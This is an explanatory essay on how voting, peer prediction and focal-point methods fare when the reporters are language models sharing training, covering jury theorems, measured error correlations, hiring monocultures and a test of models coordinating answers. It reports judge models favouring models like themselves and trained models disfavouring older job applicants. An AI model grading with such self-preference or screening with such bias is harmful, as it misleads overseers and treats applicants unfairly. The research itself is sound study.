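# Voting, peer prediction and focal-point oracles when the reporters share one AI model

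## Why agreement is evidence, and what a shared model does to it

When nobody can look up the answer to a question, people often ask several sources and see whether they agree. Courts seat a dozen people on a jury partly for this reason, and journals send a manuscript to more than one referee. In recent years, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have taken over much of the answering. Developers ask a model the same question many times and keep the most common answer, or they use panels of models to grade other models' work. Economists have designed payments for people whose reports help predict other people's reports, and some blockchain projects settle disputed facts by a vote that pays whoever sided with the majority.

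In all these methods, each reporter, here usually a language model, supplies an answer, a vote or a rating. An aggregation rule, such as majority vote, turns the reports into one answer. These methods are attractive because they don't need the ground truth, which is the correct answer established without the reporters. They rely on agreement instead, which works when the truth is the most likely explanation for it. If two strangers separately write down the same number plate, they have almost certainly both seen the car. If both copied the number from one newspaper, they count as only one witness, and a misprint would appear in both notebooks.

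Language models bring the newspaper problem in an extreme form, because a crowd of them may consist of one model run many times.

### Copies, fine-tunes and temperature

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train a base model on a large, broad body of text. They can then train it further for a particular purpose, such as following instructions or legal drafting, to produce a fine-tune. Fine-tunes of one base model keep most of what it learned from its original training text. Copies are even more alike, because they are instances of the same model, perhaps with different prompts or random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draws).

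Copies can give different answers to one question because of those draws, and a setting, the temperature, governs how much they differ. At temperature T the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. A temperature of 1 leaves these figures alone. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, which after rescaling makes 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 2 takes square roots and makes 55% and 45%. Near zero, "yes" comes out every time and all the copies answer alike. No temperature puts "no" ahead. (Over a long chain of tokens the commonest final answer can shift with temperature, but each single draw keeps its order.)

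Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* that models working on the same problem tend to share pretraining text, biases from later training, and the influence of a common prompt. Models from different companies share some of this. Copies of one model share all of it unless someone varies the prompt, and otherwise differ only in their random sampling.

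### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority. In his argument, an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, independently of the others. The majority's chance of being right then rises with n and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share that are correct settles near p, and so above one half.

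The chance that exactly k of the n voters are right is C(n,k)·pᵏ·(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) counts the ways to choose k voters out of n. Adding this up over every k larger than n/2 gives the majority's accuracy. If each voter is right 69% of the time, the majority is right 88.8% of the time with nine voters and 99.997% of the time with 101, which is one wrong verdict in about 29,000 questions. The majority is more accurate than its members because they make their mistakes in different places, and the voters who are right usually outvote those who are wrong.

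Under the same assumptions, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵈ). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives this formula for panels of AI advisers. If p is 69%, each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by about 2.2. A five-to-four verdict is then right 69% of the time, no more often than a single voter, while a nine-to-nothing verdict is right 99.93% of the time.

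Real panels of models fall well short of this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other. Each model agreed with the human majority roughly 68% of the time. When all nine gave the same label, it was right in 90.9% of cases, compared with the 99.99% Kohli gives for independent voters. A unanimous label was therefore more reliable than a single model's, but it was wrong about one time in eleven instead of one in ten thousand.

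The independence assumption failed. It is less safe than it seems, because keeping voters apart does not make their votes independent. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, and according to the encyclopedia entry, shared evidence, shared concepts and even a noisy room will make their errors coincide. Dietrich and List (2004) test the assumption in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In their example, an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted "not guilty". Under Condorcet's assumption, those ten votes carry no information about the eleventh. But any sensible observer would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to go wrong too.

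### How many votes a crowd is worth

Statisticians have a standard way to price this kind of dependence. Let Yᵢ equal 1 if voter i is right on a randomly chosen question and 0 otherwise. Each Yᵢ has mean p and variance p(1−p). Let r be the mean correlation between the correctness of two different voters, taken over all pairs, so that the average pair has covariance r·p(1−p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the n variances plus the covariances of the n(n−1) ordered pairs:

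Var(Y₁ + … + Yₙ) = n·p(1−p) + n(n−1)·r·p(1−p)

Division by n² gives the variance of the average, which is the share of voters who are right:

Var(average) = [p(1−p)/n] · [1 + (n−1)r]

For m independent voters the variance would be p(1−p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as that of the actual ones:

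effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

When r is zero, this equals n, and when r is one, it equals a single vote. In between, it rises towards 1/r as voters join but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes count as about ten independent ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates that, at the same correlation, the tenth vote adds a quarter of an independent vote and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth of one. It traces the formula to survey research, where people in one household resemble each other, so interviewing all of them yields less information than the head count suggests. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown a similar result for numerical estimates, with a set of dependent sources equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

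Correlations measured among language models are much higher than 0.1. In Kohli's panel r was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) extended the analysis to 32 judges and still found only about two independent votes. In a test with 21 combinations of model and prompt, *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Together the 21 were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though they outperformed every individual member.

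### The limit that more voters cannot pass

A majority vote can still be reliable when the effective number is two. The effective number describes how widely the share of correct votes varies from question to question, but the majority is right whenever that share is above one half.

Suppose that everything the voters have in common on a given question, from its wording to their training data, fixes one probability a that any of them answers it correctly, and that beyond this they err independently. As voters join, the share of correct votes on that question approaches a. If a is above one half, a large enough majority is right. If a is below one half, a large enough majority is wrong, and adding voters only makes it more reliably wrong. Over many questions, then:

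chance of a wrong majority → share of questions on which a is below one half

When a is exactly one half, the vote remains a coin toss, so those questions add half their share to the errors. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the result for any group of solvers whose errors have a common cause. Dietrich and List reached a similar result for juries, where accuracy tends to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the wind has carried an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, a thousand jurors will be misled just as twelve would be. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) derives the ceiling for language models and shows that it is set by how deceptive the questions are.

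Condorcet's theorem still holds under a weaker condition, that voters are independent given the circumstances they share. But this version also requires each voter to be better than chance under every one of those circumstances, including the misleading ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a dilemma. If only a few circumstances are taken as given, the voters are competent on average but still dependent. Taking all of them as given makes the voters independent, but there will almost inevitably be cases in which they do worse than chance. A more modest theorem remains defensible, in which larger groups do better but never become infallible, though even that requires voters who are strongly right more often than they are strongly wrong.

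The remaining error depends on how difficulty is spread across questions. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that a single factor with a bell-shaped distribution raises or lowers all the models' accuracy together. Some error then remains at any positive correlation, because the tail of the distribution always includes a few questions on which every model falls below chance. For models that are right 69% of the time, their formula gives a remaining error of about 6% when the underlying correlation is 0.1 and about 24% when it is 0.5. The bell shape seems to be a serviceable assumption. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of this kind to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and the fitted model predicted the losses from error on questions not used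 in the fitting.

### Two crowds with the same average

Two invented crowds show how much the spread matters. Members of the misled crowd are right 90% of the time on 70% of questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Members of the hesitant crowd are right 95% of the time on 35% of questions and 55% of the time on the rest. Both average exactly 69%, so testing voters individually would not tell the crowds apart.

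| Number of voters | Independent voters, 69% on every question | Misled crowd | Hesitant crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 71.2% | 72.1% |
| 9 | 88.8% | 70.5% | 75.4% |
| 101 | 99.997% | 70.0% | 89.8% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 70.0% | 99.95% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% | 100% |

As the misled crowd grows without limit, its majority gets all its good questions right and all its bad questions wrong, so its accuracy approaches 70%, one percentage point above a single member's. The hesitant crowd is never below chance on any question, and its majority's accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. This happens slowly because a lead of 55 to 45 is hard to detect in a small sample.

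In this model the correlation r is the variance of a divided by p(1−p), which is 0.48 for the misled crowd and 0.17 for the hesitant one. The hesitant crowd is therefore never worth six effective votes, yet its majority still becomes infallible as the crowd grows. A less correlated crowd can also be less accurate once it is large. Suppose voters are right 40% of the time on one question in ten and a little over 72% of the time on the others. They again average 69%, and their correlation is only 0.04. Nine of them beat nine members of the hesitant crowd, 86% to 75%, but a thousand of them reach only 90%, far behind the hesitant crowd at that size. Correlation slows the improvement from adding voters, but adding voters makes the majority worse on questions where a shared influence pushes their accuracy below chance.

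The misled crowd does best with three voters and then gets slightly worse. Liu (2026) explains such turns in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* Two additional voters can change a verdict only if a single vote decided it before. Such close votes soon disappear on questions where a is far from one half but keep occurring on questions where it is nearer one half, so those questions determine how accuracy changes later. In the misled crowd, accuracy on the 90% questions can rise little after three votes, while accuracy on the 20% questions can still fall. Liu constructs five crowds whose members are each right three times in four. As votes accumulate, one crowd's accuracy stays level, one falls quickly and one climbs slowly, and in the remaining two an early gain or loss later reverses. Liu also cites an experiment in which the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice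 physics questions first rose and then fell with more calls.

Accuracy can also decline so slowly as the group grows that a trial of ordinary size would miss it. In Dietrich's example in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, half the problems are easy and half are hard. Voters are right 99% of the time on the easy ones and 49% on the hard ones, so a single voter averages 74%. By the binomial formula, the majority of a crowd of 101 is right 71% of the time, and accuracy doesn't fall to 51% until the crowd reaches around ten thousand.

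### One model, many samples

Copies of a single model at a fixed temperature fit the shared-cause picture almost perfectly. Each run is a fresh draw from the same probabilities, so the copies are independent on any one question, and they are correlated only because the same questions are hard for all of them. Bay and Yearick checked this on a small Llama model from Meta, which had answered 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each at temperature 0.8, in five separate sessions. The correlation left over within a problem was about 0.0007. In a second set of records, two larger Llama models had produced ten thousand solutions to each problem, and the correlation across problems was between 0.41 and 0.61. For estimating a model's average score, ten thousand attempts at a problem gave about as much information as two.

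Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most common one even with less than half the votes. The usual rule is therefore a plurality vote, which returns the most common answer. The small Llama model was right in about 27% of single attempts. Plurality voting raised that to 45% by about 64 samples, after which accuracy stopped improving. If the correct answer had needed more than half the votes, even an unlimited number of samples would have got only 20% of the problems right. More than half of the success under plurality voting therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with errors scattered enough that the correct answer was still the most common. This benefit of polling copies depends on their mistakes being different from one another. The correct answer appeared at least once in 256 attempts for 88% of problems, so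 for nearly half of all the problems, the model produced the right answer but the vote did not select it.

More samples would not have helped with those problems, because voting finds the answer the model gives most often. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that if A answers are possible and the most common leads the next by a margin g in probability, a vote over K samples returns it with probability at least 1 − (A−1)·exp(−Kg²/2). With five possible answers and a margin of 20 percentage points, 300 samples return the most common answer with at least 99% probability, whether or not it is correct.

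Giving one model different prompts makes its errors slightly less correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three versions of one model, each given different examples and context, to classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. Three classifiers with the same accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. The vote could correct the 24% to 30% of each version's errors that neither of the others made, but for the rest, at least one other version was also wrong.

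Using different models can help more. Turkmen and colleagues give the example of a medical exam question on transport inside nerve cells. Four models from four developers, with an average accuracy of 72%, got it right by three votes to one. A set of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% got it wrong because nearly all of them made the same mistake. One hand-picked question is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why a group's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether its majority answer is right.

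Agreement among copies of one model could always mean only that the model usually gives that answer, whether or not it is true. Voting relies on agreement to show that separate attempts at a question converged on the correct answer. Peer prediction, which pays a reporter by how well its report predicts the reports of others, relies on agreement to show that the reporters observed the same fact. A Schelling-coin oracle, which pays the voters who sided with the majority, relies on agreement to show that each voter expected the others to give the true answer.

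## Shared mistakes across hundreds of models, and their effect on hiring

Copies of one model share its mistakes, so an obvious remedy is to ask models from different companies. How much that helps depends on whether those models make different mistakes. Researchers can check this using leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by their scores on standard tests, because some publish every model's answer to every question.

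*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets. The first comes from the AI company Hugging Face's leaderboard and contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The second comes from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard and covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, the researchers had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers themselves rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand, as a stand-in for ground truth.

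### When both models are wrong

Accurate models often agree because they are both right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, give the same answer to at least 81% of questions. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong option. Models picking at random among the wrong options would match a third of the time on Helm, which has three wrong options per question, and 12.7% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine.

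When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm did so more often than chance. Some of the pairs that agreed most were related, such as two Llama models, one of which was probably developed from the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

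A regression then estimated how much each shared feature adds. Because no résumé rating is simply wrong, the résumé figures are correlations between two models' differences from the human rating.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Same company | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.02 (within the margin of error) |
| Same architecture | +0.08 | no data | no data |
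| Both one standard deviation more accurate | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.09 |

On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy with no declared tie give the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both miss, 27 percentage points above the random rate. Sharing both a company and an architecture adds 14 points, so most of the excess agreement exists without a declared tie. The excess also grows as models improve. On Helm, two models that are both one standard deviation better than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss.

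The random rate is too low a baseline, though, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose that three quarters of all wrong answers to a question fall on one option and the rest divide evenly between the other two. When two models err independently, they would then give the same wrong answer 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), which is almost exactly the Helm figure. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. For each pair among their 38 models, they use the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question match, and they count only the agreement above that rate. But this correction understates shared mistakes, because a mistake that all 38 models learned from the same web pages becomes part of the baseline and is not counted.

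### Better models, more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link with accuracy using a measure they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right, so two models that are always wrong in different ways count as perfectly alike. CAPA compares the answers themselves and the probability each model gives to each option. Two models that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 between the same two options therefore count as nearly identical, even though their top answers differ.

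Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the two models' probabilities for option o, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and let k be the number of options. Then:

observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o)

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂) · average of 1/(k−1)

CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions, and always put all their probability on one option, would agree by chance on 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 52%, of questions. If they actually agree on 76%, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical models that are fully confident.

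Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models, from small early ones such as Pythia up to Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, on two broad collections of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its own band. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, including in all 14 subjects of the larger test. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. When a stronger model was trained on a weaker model's labels, it improved less if the two had similar errors to begin with.

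This confirmation is only partly independent, because both teams took their data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so many of the models and questions overlap. Kim and colleagues' Helm and résumé results are better evidence that the trend is not limited to one test.

Most of the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested newer ones by asking six frontier models from the GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini families to choose the better of two responses. On a benchmark where they averaged 89% accuracy, the correlation between errors was 0.42 for models from different providers and 0.40 among the Gemini models alone, so changing provider made the frontier models' errors almost no more independent. The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a weaker open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

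However, accuracy may not be the reason. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the frontier models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, but the errors of the GPT, Claude and Grok models were still far more correlated than those of the open-weight judges.

### What a lower correlation buys

Even where changing the model family does lower the correlation, the two models may share nearly as many mistakes as before. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why. They look at false claims and ask how often two models both accept one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

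shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1−p₁)) · √(p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is what correlation adds. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.36, they both err on 9.8% of the false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it more, to 6.8%.

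The experiments covered 15 open-weight models from five families, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims. The researchers read each model's verdict from its text output and with probes, simple classifiers that work from the model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared error rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared error in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

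Part of the disappointing result came from the sample. Two families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Leaving them out removed the rise with the second probe but did not produce a gain.

Probes made fewer shared errors than text outputs (9.1% against 13.3%) when both accepted the same number of claims. Almost all of the improvement came from the first term of the formula, because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs.

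Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, whichever claim is true. This gives only a minimum for the amount of shared error, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which look the same as agreement on the truth. On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the errors that the text outputs shared.

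### Hard questions, faulty answer keys and common training

The remedy for a shared error depends on its cause. If the answer key is faulty, the models may have been right. If the question is misleading, a new model may get it wrong too. But if the error comes from training the models share, a model trained differently might avoid it.

Faulty answer keys explain the most extreme cases of agreement. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 missed the same 160. If the models had chosen at random among nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one, but the actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six more 36 of them did. In six of those seven cases, the key was wrong or more than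 one option was correct, so near-unanimous agreement against the key was usually good evidence for the models' answer.

Such mistakes in the key can also exaggerate the link between accuracy and shared error. Suppose that 3% of the answers in a key are wrong and that good models answer those questions correctly. A model that scores 60% has 40 apparent errors per hundred questions, three of which are really correct answers. A model that scores 90% has only ten apparent errors, including the same three. Two models that score 90% will therefore seem to share many of their mistakes, because the key marks the same correct answers wrong for both.

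But faulty answer keys do not seem to be the main cause of the shared mistakes. Bradley regarded the seven questions as exceptional. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. After the influence of extreme values was limited, two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as doubtful, but removing them changed the models' common error by only 5.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found higher error correlations on carefully curated statements, which have almost no labelling mistakes, than on the noisiest of their five datasets.

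Difficulty makes models fail on the same questions, but does not by itself make them choose the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models got them right and measured the models' similarity within each group. Similarity was almost constant across groups, with a slight rise on the hardest questions, so difficulty alone probably does not explain why better models are more alike. But this grouping does not separate questions that are hard for anyone from those that are hard because of what these models learned.

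Some answer options evidently attract a model by their wording alone, so the question may not always be what misleads it. Bradley took nine reading-comprehension problems, removed the passages and put each problem to GPT-4o 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the problems, the model picked the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When Bradley also removed the question and asked the model to choose from the answers alone, its choices were still far from even.

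Even on hard questions, the models do not always all fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which drew on 67 frontier models, reports that every model failed on the same 5% or so of a set of open-ended mathematics problems. But for each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models gave the right answer. Some of those right answers could be lucky guesses, since the science questions are multiple-choice. Even when a minority of models can work out the answer, the majority can still outvote them.

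The best way to test the effect of common training is to change the training and keep the questions fixed. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, did this with small classifiers that predicted facts about people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. They measured homogenization as the rate at which all the models failed the same person, divided by the rate that independent failures would produce. If two models each fail 10% of people, independent failures would overlap on 1%, so an actual overlap of 3% gives a ratio of 3. Models trained on the same people generally had a higher ratio than models trained on different people from the same population. The two groups had almost identical error rates, so accuracy scores would not have revealed the difference.

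Sharing a base model had a less predictable effect. For photographs of celebrities, Bommasani and colleagues compared classifiers built on CLIP, a base model for images, with classifiers trained from scratch. The classifiers trained from scratch failed on the same people more often, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that these classifiers had picked up peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training reduced this effect. Among image and text classifiers that shared a base model, those that trained only a final layer on top of the unchanged base model had the most similar failures. Fine-tuning the base model made failures less alike.

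With language models, later training can have the opposite effect. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models from ten companies, all released in 2025 or later. The base version and the further-trained version of each model chose between two applicants for a job. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% for the base versions to 17.3% for the trained ones.

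Part of that rise came from the trained versions being better at matching skills to jobs, which made them agree more about who was suitable. But they were also 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten models. Better judgement of skills can't explain this shift, because the researchers varied age, race and gender while keeping the rest of each profile the same. In the one model family whose intermediate versions were public, the age bias came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in matching skills.

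Retraining models on the same data may not remove their shared mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors that come from the data from errors that come from the random seed used in training. New seeds can fix seed errors. Data errors can arise when a sample misses a small group. If a group of qualified people makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on such a sample may reject the whole group, whatever its seed. With 500 people, the chance falls below 1%. The remedy for data errors is to use more data or to train each model on separate data.

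### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

Decision-makers form a monoculture when many of them rely on the same model or closely related models. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even under ordinary conditions and when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

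In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses the algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the top remaining candidate on its list.

Suppose there are three candidates, only one of whom is any good. One of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor for every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Let the factor be 2 for a firm's own ranking and 2.22 for the algorithm's. A firm's own ranking then puts the good candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm's does so 60.5% of the time. A firm's chance of hiring the good candidate depends on both firms' choices:

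| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

A firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both adopt it, each has a 43.9% chance, down from 44.2% when neither did.

A shared ranking hurts the firm that hires second. When the firms have separate rankings, the second firm uses its own to choose from the remaining candidates, and it gets the good candidate 31.3% of the time. With a shared ranking, it can only take the runner-up, who is the good candidate 27.2% of the time. That loss is greater than the first firm's gain in accuracy.

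Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, each one's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when the earlier one uses a less accurate ranking. They consider an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well on average with the algorithm or with its own ranking. If both firms adopt it, each therefore does only as well as a firm that keeps its own ranking against a rival with the algorithm. The rival's algorithm doesn't affect such a firm when it hires first, but by the second condition the firm does worse when it hires second. Both firms are therefore worse off than if neither had adopted the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly better, each firm does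 strictly better by adopting it, but their combined result is still worse than if neither had.

The harm in this model is often small. In the three-candidate example, it occurs only when the algorithm's factor lies between about 2.13 and 2.31. Above that range, the algorithm is accurate enough for both firms to gain, and below it, a firm whose rival has switched to the algorithm does better by keeping its own ranking. In another of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the loss is about 4%. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference, and with some kinds of error a firm may do better by using the same ranking as its rival. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seriously threaten overall welfare.

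### Applicants whom every firm rejects

Some applicants can fare very badly even when firms' average losses are small. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms filling the same kind of job, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, roughly the share expected with only five or six independent firms. If every firm had used the same model, 75% would have received none.

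These figures come from only 60 résumés, and some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. Records of real applications show a smaller effect. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million such records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for 156 employers. Its algorithms, which are not language models, score people on how they play a set of online games. They advised against 42% of applications on average. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms advised rejecting 4% from all ten. If every position had rejected people independently at the average rate, about one in 6,000 would have been rejected from all ten.

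Applying more widely did help. The researchers ran every applicant through every pymetrics model, and no applicant was rejected by all of them. But a person would have needed to send 25 applications to bring the chance of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and the rate of universal rejection was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce.

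In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) object that such counts leave out the job market. If firms have a fixed number of places and fill them all, the same number of people find work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A monoculture changes which people are hired and where they work. Someone who scores well with a shared algorithm scores well at every firm, receives many offers and can take the best one. In Peng and Garg's model, everyone who finds a job under monoculture gets their first choice of firm, so applicants are better off on average.

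Monoculture hurts the firms and some of the strongest applicants. When many firms judge independently, a good applicant who has bad luck at one firm will probably impress another. Almost all the jobs then go to the best people, even if each firm's judgement is poor, provided that very large errors are rare enough. Under monoculture, one unlucky score shuts a good applicant out of every firm. Peng and Garg also note that their result does not address biases against particular groups, which a shared algorithm could spread through a whole market.

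Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by matching 60 applicants with 30 firms that each had one vacancy. As predicted, applicants who found a job got one at a firm they ranked higher when all firms used the same language model than when firms used different ones. Sending many applications also helped less. Sending 30 instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when every firm used the same model, but multiplied it by about seven when firms chose at random.

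The prediction for firms was only partly right. Of the arrangements with language models, using one randomly chosen model everywhere gave the worst hires. But the best hires came when firms used the newest model from each company. Although those models made more similar errors than a random selection did, their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

Firms can also respond to a monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the losses stay modest if firms can choose whether to adopt the common algorithm, and supports this with simulations of both kinds of market. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms that take their rivals' likely choices into account do much better as a group than firms that work down the shared list.

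## The same answers to questions with no single right answer

People can often match each other's choices without communicating, even when no choice is better than another. The option people choose when they try to do this is called a focal point. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a puzzle about two strangers who have to meet in New York City but have not agreed on a place. In a 2005 interview with Steelman, *Thomas Schelling*, he said that many of the first people to answer were students, and that a large share of them chose the information desk at Grand Central Station.

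The students chose Grand Central because most students in New England in the 1950s attended men's or women's colleges, couples often met in New York, and all their trains went to Grand Central. When Schelling asked later students the same question, they almost never gave that answer. The idea came from a road trip on which Schelling and two friends each worked out, without discussing it, where to meet if they lost each other in a strange city. All three chose the main post office; before leaving, each had given his mother a list of cities where he would collect his mail.

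A focal point therefore shows what people have in common. That is enough for them to find each other, but the focal point is poor evidence about anything else. Language models have far more in common than three friends in a car, so we might expect them to share many focal points.

### Models that try to match each other

The forum post *Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes a small test in which the author gave 75 short prompts to five reasoning models from different companies: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The author told each model it would earn a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer.

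All five models answered "7" to "A number between 1 and 10" and "pond" to "A minor lake". Four answered "An unusual phrase" with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. But the models did not all agree on "An island" or "A moon", which the author had expected to be easy. Grok answered "Grok" to "An AI model". It also answered "llama" to "An animal", while the others chose dogs and cats. "A rich man" drew five different answers. The scores imply that two models matched on about 43% of prompts overall.

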